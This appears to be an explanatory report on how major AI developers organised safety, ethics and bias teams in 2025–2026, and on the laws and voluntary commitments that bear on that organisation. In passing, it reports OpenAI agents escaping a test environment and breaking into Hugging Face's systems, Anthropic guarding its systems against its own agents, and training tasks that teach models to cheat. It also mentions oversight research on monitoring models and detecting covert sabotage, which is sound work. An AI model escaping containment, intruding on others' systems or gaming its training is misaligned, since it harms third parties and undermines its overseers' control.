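OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its most advanced models could cause catastrophes. Madry, the team's first leader, is still on leave from his professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Under him, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets risk levels for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The company reassigned Madry to work on AI reasoning in mid-2024, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

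Quiñonero Candela led the preparedness team next and moved to other work in 2025. That December, Altman publicly advertised for a new head of preparedness, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic. He held the post for about five months. The team had at least three heads in under three years. A written framework can preserve some of the work through such changes because it records the thresholds, but it can't replace a leader who has been at the company long enough to win an argument about a launch.

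### The July 2026 reorganisation

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and took over Safety Systems from Weng in 2024. His responsibilities included alignment of OpenAI's models and the preparedness evaluations, so by 2026 Preparedness was probably part of his department or close to it.

Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, who took the new position of vice president of research and safety. Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems during the search for a permanent head. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* notes that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness at that point.

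Chen's reason was that safety work should be integrated with the development of frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

Glaese now answers for both research and safety. If a safety lead wants another month of testing and a research lead wants to go ahead, she can settle the disagreement herself. Under separate managers, it would have gone to an executive above both. TNW describes the change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

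OpenAI's merger of safety and research was in the news before its agents, which had escaped from a test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The merger therefore can't have been a response to the attack, though coverage of the reorganisation often mentions it. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

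There is also little sign that Heidecke left in protest. Free Press Journal connects his exit to the restructuring, not to any stated disagreement over safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) places it in a larger leadership shake-up. By August, Business Insider had counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI that year, including people who ran finance and operations. With so many departures, one safety leader's exit is weaker evidence about safety than it would be at a stable company.

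### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relays the explanation that OpenAI was simplifying its structure ahead of a planned stock market listing.

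OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

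Neither side disputes that different senior people are now responsible for biological and for cyber risk. The Next Web also reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and now works on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build better AI systems. This fits the third subject on OpenAI's list, though the company did not say he leads it.

Whether these people still form a team depends on how much authority Jain has over them. The existing teams that the Financial Times mentions may belong to her own department. If so, OpenAI removed the head of preparedness but left his staff roughly where they were. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI didn't name any of the subject leads in its statement, give a headcount, or say who, if anyone, had replaced Scandinaro.

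A single head might matter when risks combine. Suppose the cyber lead finds that a new model is slightly below the company's highest risk level, and the self-improvement lead finds the same in her area. Either result alone would permit the next step, but a model that is good at both breaking into computers and improving AI is more worrying than one that is good at only one of them. Somebody has to read both reports and be willing to ask for a delay. That was the head of preparedness's main job, but it is one of many duties for Jain, who is also responsible for the safety of everyday products.

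OpenAI continued to apply the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating. Infobae reported that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that it later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. So the company could still slow a launch after July. But much of Astra's testing may have begun under the old arrangement, and a company under investigation for a serious security incident has unusually strong reasons to be careful.

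### Ethics work after Chloé Bakalar

OpenAI's ethics work was much smaller. Its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left at the end of July 2026, less than a year after she joined. The company did not announce her departure, which the Financial Times reported on 10 August. Free Press Journal describes her as OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and says the company had no replacement for her.

Bakalar had spent nearly six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist, and was there when Meta broke up both of its responsible-AI teams. At OpenAI she worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness.

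OpenAI thanked Bakalar and said that no single person or team is responsible for AI ethics there. Its statement, reported in IT之家's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026), said that ethical considerations are part of how the company builds its models and that several research teams contribute. Microsoft and Meta gave similar assurances when they moved their ethics staff into product groups. OpenAI's assurance is even harder to test because the company never had an ethics team whose members one could follow to their next jobs.

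OpenAI had more than one person working on harms to ordinary users. Safety Systems has handled product misuse since 2023, and a model policy team has worked on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. But these staff mostly decide how a particular model should behave. Bakalar's questions were broader, and researchers who are trying to finish a model have little reason to take them up unless a manager asks.

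### The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee

Two bodies sit above the safety teams. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews capability test results and proposed safeguards under the Preparedness Framework and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, the same month it dissolved Superalignment. Altman was a member until that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* describes the committee as the final check, with the power to approve or refuse the release of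 a new model.

Part of that power comes from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to restructure the commercial company, and in October 2025 they agreed on conditions. The committee had to remain part of the nonprofit. Its chair may attend the commercial board's meetings but may not be a member of that board. The committee can demand further safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In safety and security decisions, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

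The committee can formally overrule everyone in the line from Jain through Glaese to the chief executive, but it relies on those same people to tell it when something is wrong. OpenAI's November 2026 account of its procedures divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, with a safety review before each new stage. It says the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions require that review and oversight.

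In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee, bringing enough expertise to question technical staff on equal terms. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the now standard method of training models on human judgments of their answers. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that OpenAI's statement about Preparedness does not meet.

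### Resignations, dismissals and outside assessors

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports published with each major launch, although Kommersant calls him the head of OpenAI's safety department. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* says there were twelve such reports in his three and a half years at the company.

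Robinson complained more about OpenAI's culture than its structure. OpenAI releases a system, watches for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes Robinson as arguing that this "guarantees periodic failures". He argued that developers should work more like nuclear power plants, where no single human error can cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, moving a safety team to another manager would change fairly little, because the pace of launches would stay the same.

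Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

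OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. Korbak said in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that a manager told him it was for how he had communicated with METR, but the manager gave no details. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni said the company had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. OpenAI said in a statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It referred to a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

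OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was, so outsiders can't check its account, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni can't answer it. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they appealed to three oversight bodies, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly or to work with outside experts. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, that fear would be a problem for the committee, which depends on what staff are willing to report.

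Madry, the first head of Preparedness, left OpenAI in May and returned later in October. He works with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on how fast AI is advancing and how the company's strategy should respond. Madry said that safety now had to become a central priority. Neither he nor Pachocki said that Madry would lead Preparedness again, so it is still unclear who runs the team.

Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but that has not happened so far. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will examine the company's models and safeguards from within. The announcement includes protocols for conversations between assessors and employees, the subject on which Korbak says he received no explanation.

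ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Apollo will look for signs that a model could secretly work against its developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. California sued OpenAI the same week. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had agreed to the conditions on the Safety and Security Committee a year earlier, alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

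## Where do the two kinds of work sit at other developers today?

Google and Meta run product-harm work and frontier safety work through separate managers, while one office at Microsoft writes rules for both. At Anthropic the same team tests models for bias and for weapons-related ability, but none of the company's research teams works mainly on fairness. These arrangements change often, and the most detailed accounts of several companies date from 2025.

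### Google

In April 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal councils in a post called *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks projects against Google's AI Principles. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director of responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of more advanced systems and recommends precautions.

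The Responsibility and Safety Council has the clearer power over releases. In its 2025 documentation for the Gemini 2.5 models, Google said this council had reviewed results from evaluators outside the development team and made the release decisions. Authority is less clearly assigned for the severe risks in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Under the February 2025 version, when a model came close to a threshold, Google would send a response plan for approval to bodies "such as" the two DeepMind councils or a company-wide Trust and Compliance Council. This wording doesn't make clear which body makes the final decision, or what happens if two of them disagree.

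In August 2024, DeepMind's AGI safety researchers published an account of their organisation, which was led by Anca Dragan and had "alignment" in its name. One part of it researched alignment and ran dangerous-capability evaluations. Another did safety training for the Gemini models of the time, so the organisation also handled a good deal of ordinary product safety.

Google's product reviewers have mostly worked in trust and safety, part of the global affairs division, since 2024. The transfer that DIGITIMES reported would move DeepMind's responsibility staff into the same division. Responsibility staff would then report to the head of global affairs, and alignment researchers to DeepMind's managers. In the company's 2025 structure, those two reporting lines had no shared manager below Sundar Pichai.

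The transfer's effect on the Responsibility and Safety Council is unclear. If the council stays at DeepMind while the responsibility staff leave, it will have to get some of its evidence from another department.

### Microsoft

Microsoft comes closest to having one office for both kinds of work. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, leads its Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report describes a Responsible AI Council above the office and a board committee above the council. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, led the council. According to John Montgomery, Scott had pressed to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, so an executive with strong reasons to launch helped lead the body that oversaw the rules.

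Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers severe risks from its most capable models, in February 2025. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews changes to the framework. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a high-risk model. Microsoft doesn't name these officers, so it is hard to say whether they also run the products.

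Microsoft's AI Red Team also does both kinds of work. The company set it up in 2018 to look for security faults in AI systems, and its work later widened. The team's paper *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025) describes one test of whether a language model could be made to run scams automatically, and another that checked an image generator for gender bias, using prompts that mentioned people without specifying their gender. The two tests need different skills, but a product group can get both from one team before launch.

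In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team. He said it would build very capable systems for uses such as medicine and keep them under human control. Until then, Microsoft had relied mostly on OpenAI for its most advanced models, so it now needed to do more frontier safety work of its own. Suleyman is responsible for both building these systems and keeping them controllable. Microsoft has said little publicly about how his researchers and Crampton's office divide the safety work.

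### Meta

In 2025, Meta changed how it reviews product risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve each new feature before release. NPR reported in May, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements.

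Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. But according to the documents, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The new process depends heavily on what the product team notices. If a team builds a feature that recommends new contacts, and nobody realises that it will introduce adult strangers to teenagers, the questionnaire answers may never mention teenagers. The system relies only on those answers, whereas an experienced reviewer might have asked about teenagers. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy.

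In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people in its risk organisation, The New York Times reported. Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told staff that the company had moved from individual manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process. By contrast, when Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, it said it would find most members other jobs.

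Meta develops its frontier models in a different part of the company, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Mark Zuckerberg created in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer. Meta cut about 600 jobs there in the same week as the risk layoffs, so that October's cuts were not limited to people who checked products. Under the February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which predates the lab, research and product teams review a model's remaining risk, with other reviewers as needed, and a "leadership team" approves the release or asks for more work. The framework does not specify whether anyone on that team is independent of the people who want to release the model.

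In June 2026 Meta hired the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes tools for testing and protecting AI systems. The hires probably give Meta more expertise in finding faults in its models and agents. Whether the founders can delay a release depends on whom they report to and what Meta has asked them to do, and neither is clear.

### Anthropic's teams

Anthropic moved part of its frontier safety work into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, in March 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder, became head of public benefit and took charge of the institute, which combined three existing research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what the company's models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy.

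SiliconANGLE (2026) gives examples of how different the work is. The Frontier Red Team had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to search the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities, and then tested whether Claude could work out by itself how to exploit them. Societal Impacts had studied when and why workers let AI agents work unsupervised. Clark still headed the Institute in November, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026).

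The regrouping left out Alignment, which studies the risks of AI models and how to keep future ones honest and harmless, and Interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Anthropic's undated *Research* page lists both alongside the Institute's three teams. Anthropic thus split its frontier safety work. The people who test models for dangerous abilities now share a leader with economists and social scientists, while alignment researchers work elsewhere in the company.

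The Frontier Red Team's place in the wider organisation is less certain. In an undated job advertisement that describes the team's focus for 2026, Anthropic places it in the Policy organisation. If the advertisement predates March, the team has since moved from Policy to the Institute. Otherwise, the Institute may itself be part of Policy. The move is more likely, because Anthropic announced an expansion of its Public Policy team on the same day as the Institute but under a different leader, Sarah Heck.

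The Institute's main purpose is to tell the public what Anthropic learns as it builds its models, though the company says the findings will also influence its own decisions. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) set out four research areas for the Institute: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and the use of AI in research and development. Work on unequal treatment could fit under everyday use, but it isn't a separate area.

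A different team, Safeguards, does much of Anthropic's bias testing. The team includes policy specialists, engineers, data scientists and people who investigate abuse, and it writes and enforces the Usage Policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the team tests a new model before release. To look for political bias, the team gives the model prompts from opposing viewpoints and compares the answers for accuracy, completeness and consistency. For example, a tester could ask for the best case for a higher minimum wage and then for the best case against it. The team also adds a person's gender, race or religion to questions about jobs or healthcare and checks whether the answers become biased.

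The same team works with governments and private companies to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A manager in Safeguards can therefore see both fairness and weapons problems in the same model. The team considers possible harms under five headings (physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy), which it uses as a guide, not a scoring system.

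The work of Anthropic's Safeguards team has changed at least one launch. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the team found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. The team then built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. This example comes from Anthropic itself, but it is more informative than a general assurance because it includes a specific problem and the fix.

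Most of the Safeguards team's enforcement happens after release and would count as trust and safety work at Google. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That figure gives some idea of the scale of enforcement but is little help in judging fairness, since a ban responds to what a user did, not to whether the model treats people equally. Anthropic does not say in its 2025 account of Safeguards who the team's head reports to.

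### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic gives one employee, the responsible scaling officer, the job of carrying out its frontier safety framework. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models based on risk assessments. The officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

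Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Company experts assess the risks and write a draft, then ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether Anthropic may go ahead with its plans. They then send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. At least 200 employees also receive the full report.

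The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. But they must approve the report when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger because other companies' models already pose it. This exception is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure can always find a rival to point to. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and has required the Trust's approval of the reviewers.

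AI Productivity reports that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over from Sam McCandlish as responsible scaling officer when Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. In November 2026 Expansión described Kaplan as chief science officer, with duties in technical research, model evaluation and risk reduction. Those duties fit the responsible scaling post but don't confirm that he still holds it. If he does, he approves the risk assessments while also holding a senior research role, a combination much like Mia Glaese's at OpenAI.

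The policy's governance rules don't specify whom the responsible scaling officer (RSO) reports to, but they suggest that some executives might report to the officer. Staff who think that Anthropic has broken the policy must be able to report it to at least one executive "who does not report to the RSO". If a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

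These documents describe no equivalent officer for bias. In a July 2026 account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic said it has thresholds for catastrophic risks and listed representation and discrimination among the other subjects it studies. A Safeguards tester who finds a serious gap between groups may well get it fixed, but Anthropic has published less about what happens after such a finding than about the steps for a Risk Report.

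### Staff moves at Anthropic in 2026

A team's permanent size can be a poor measure of how much safety work a company is doing, because staff from other teams can join that work temporarily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed on 31 August that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The push had begun in early April. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

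Anthropic also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The main aim was to protect the company's systems and model files from attackers and from its own AI agents. Privacy is usually a responsible-AI subject, but the measures Anthropic described, such as limiting access to customer data, were mostly computer security and had little to do with whether Claude treats different groups equally.

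The people who prepare Anthropic's training tasks do some of its alignment work. A badly designed task in reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than staff could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, had their owners test and repair them, and required new approval before anyone could use a repaired task. Checks during the freeze found problems in more than 10% of the training environments, the settings in which a model practises.

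The owners and specialist monitoring staff shared this work, so safety staff were not clearly separate from everyone else. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. A head count of the Alignment team would leave out the other people doing this work and would not show its failures.

Anthropic later moved more people. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the groups that train and run models, and that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay.

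These destinations are almost the same as the headings of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which groups the company's goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic says many of the goals need people from several departments. Temporary moves are one way to supply them, though they make it harder to know how many people will still be doing the work a year later.

### Amazon and xAI

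Amazon has responsible-AI specialists in its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, which lists fairness among the properties it wants AI systems to have. Other specialists work with the group that builds Amazon's own Nova models. Amazon handles severe risks separately, under its Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025. Evaluators report any result above a threshold to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Reporting to the chief security officer means that someone who doesn't build the model sees the result, but senior leaders still decide what to do. Amazon put model development under Peter DeSantis in December 2025, so the senior vice president who receives these reports has probably changed.

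xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has published less about its teams. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 it covered malicious use and loss of control, and said that it intended to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers. It did not name them. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. That month a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, which is one person's view, but the company has offered little public detail about its safety staff to set against it.

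In January 2026, regulators in several countries questioned xAI after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. A team working on biological weapons or loss of control might have had no reason to test for this kind of product harm before launch.

### The arrangements compared

The table gives the latest date for which each arrangement is reasonably clear. OpenAI's row is based on reports by Stan and Engadget that the company merged safety and research, and on its later statements.

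| Company and date | Bias and product harm | Capability tests and alignment | Reporting lines | Pattern | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025–2026 | Trust and safety; responsibility staff moving from DeepMind | Alignment and AGI safety teams at DeepMind | Global affairs for one, DeepMind for the other | Two separate chains | Which council has the last word |
| Microsoft, 2024–2025 | Office of Responsible AI; AI Red Team | The same two, plus the superintelligence team | Responsible AI Council above the office; Suleyman leads the superintelligence team | One office for both | How Suleyman's team and the office divide safety work |
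| Meta, 2025–2026 | Product risk review, largely automated | Superintelligence Labs | Protti for product risk, Wang for the lab | Two separate chains | Who sits on the leadership team that approves releases |
| Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Safeguards; some research in Societal Impacts | Alignment, Frontier Red Team and Safeguards | Clark for the Institute; the chief executive and scaling officer approve Risk Reports | One team tests for both, with little named fairness staff | Whom Safeguards and the scaling officer report to |
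| Amazon, 2025 | Specialists in the cloud division and the model group | Evaluators for the Nova models | Severe results go to the heads of model development and security, and to lawyers | Probably two separate chains | How many people do each kind of work |
| xAI, 2025–2026 | No clearly identified team | Unnamed risk owners | Not disclosed | Frontier safety with little named fairness staff | Names, numbers and managers of safety staff |
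| OpenAI, 2026 | Safety Systems and a model policy team | Safety Systems, including preparedness work | Jain, then Glaese | Frontier safety with little named fairness staff | Who, if anyone, heads Preparedness |

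## Which laws and standards tell developers how to organise this work?

None of the main AI laws in the EU and the United States requires a developer to have a particular safety or ethics team. The laws on catastrophic risk mostly require large developers to write down how they manage that risk and to follow what they wrote. Rules on bias apply to particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and many of the duties fall on the company that uses a system rather than the one that trained the model.

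### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed provisions are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code or in some other way. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

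Signatories promise to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, and the Code describes one acceptable way to do it:

- Oversight belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run research or products. They manage the risks that their own work creates, and give parts of the job to managers below them.
- Support and monitoring belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who carries out risk assessments and must not also run research or products.
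- Assurance belongs to someone like a head of internal audit, who tells the board or other oversight body whether the whole process is adequate.

The scheme resembles the three lines of defence that banks use. Signatories may choose a different arrangement, but those that adopt this one are presumed to have defined responsibilities properly.

Under the Code, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could own the risks of the models her researchers train, but she could not also be the monitoring executive. To get the presumption, OpenAI would need to give that second role to someone of similar standing outside research, with enough staff to assess risks. The Code therefore allows OpenAI to merge safety and research, provided that Glaese isn't the only person checking the risks.

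Signatories also promise appropriate resources for the people who hold these responsibilities, including staff, money, information and computing power, but the Code sets no minimum for any of them. It is more specific about evaluations. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests and says that evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. An evaluation team could cite these provisions in an argument with management. They might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team less, because it researched future systems rather than the risks of a model about to be released.

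The Code gives examples of signs of a good culture but does not make each one a separate duty. They include giving risk staff enough independence to make unbiased assessments, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks if they have reasonable grounds to believe that information.

A signatory's framework must explain who holds which responsibility. The company has to keep it up to date, record how and why it changed, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving a new version. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. So the AI Office might know who is responsible for catastrophic-risk testing at OpenAI without the public knowing.

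### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The framework must describe ten things, including the company's "internal governance practices" for making sure that it carries out the rest. The legislature did not specify those practices, and according to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so a short paragraph naming a responsible executive might well be enough to meet this requirement.

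Whether a company must disclose a reorganisation depends on what is in its framework. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term.

Suppose a company's framework assigns every capability test to a preparedness team, which reports the results to a board committee. If the company dissolves that team, it has to rewrite the passage, and the change is probably material because it affects who does the tests. If it leaves the passage unchanged, it no longer complies with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But if the framework assigns the tests only to "qualified staff", the company can dissolve the team without changing the text. The law thus gives companies a reason to describe their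 organisation vaguely. The 30-day rule doesn't cover a post or team that appears only in a separate voluntary policy.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This rule could apply if a company falsely denied that it had disbanded a catastrophic-risk team.

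The California law's whistleblower provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by loss of control of a model. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

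The dispute over Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shows the limits of these provisions. They might protect an internal warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models, if the person who gave it reasonably believed the danger was specific and substantial. They probably would not protect the same warning to METR, because an outside nonprofit is not on the list of protected recipients. They do not cover a fairness auditor who finds that a product works badly for darker-skinned women. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

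### New York and Illinois

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act would have required developers to designate senior compliance personnel as part of a safety protocol. The amended law replaces the protocol with a framework that describes internal governance, much like California's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that developers must still identify responsible contacts. However, a contact for regulators need not have any authority over a launch.

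The final version of New York's RAISE Act is dated 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, so the state's requirements may become more specific. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text does not require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers.

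Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires annual audits by an independent third party, beginning a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says that auditors must judge whether a company complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company then publishes a summary. The law also gives employees confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

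An auditor could ask who took over a dissolved team's tests and whether those people have run them. Nobody outside Microsoft or Meta could ask this about their ethics teams. But the Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself, and a vague framework is easy to satisfy.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to calling for a dedicated team. Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments.

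The accord has four layers. Companies promise internal controls on their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They will also "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and any problems get fixed, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls, and an independent board committee will receive reports from all of them.

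The text doesn't set a minimum size or budget for the internal team, or place it outside research. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. OpenAI already has a board-level committee of this kind and must keep it under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That agreement is a firmer commitment than the accord, but it binds only OpenAI.

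### Who is responsible for bias?

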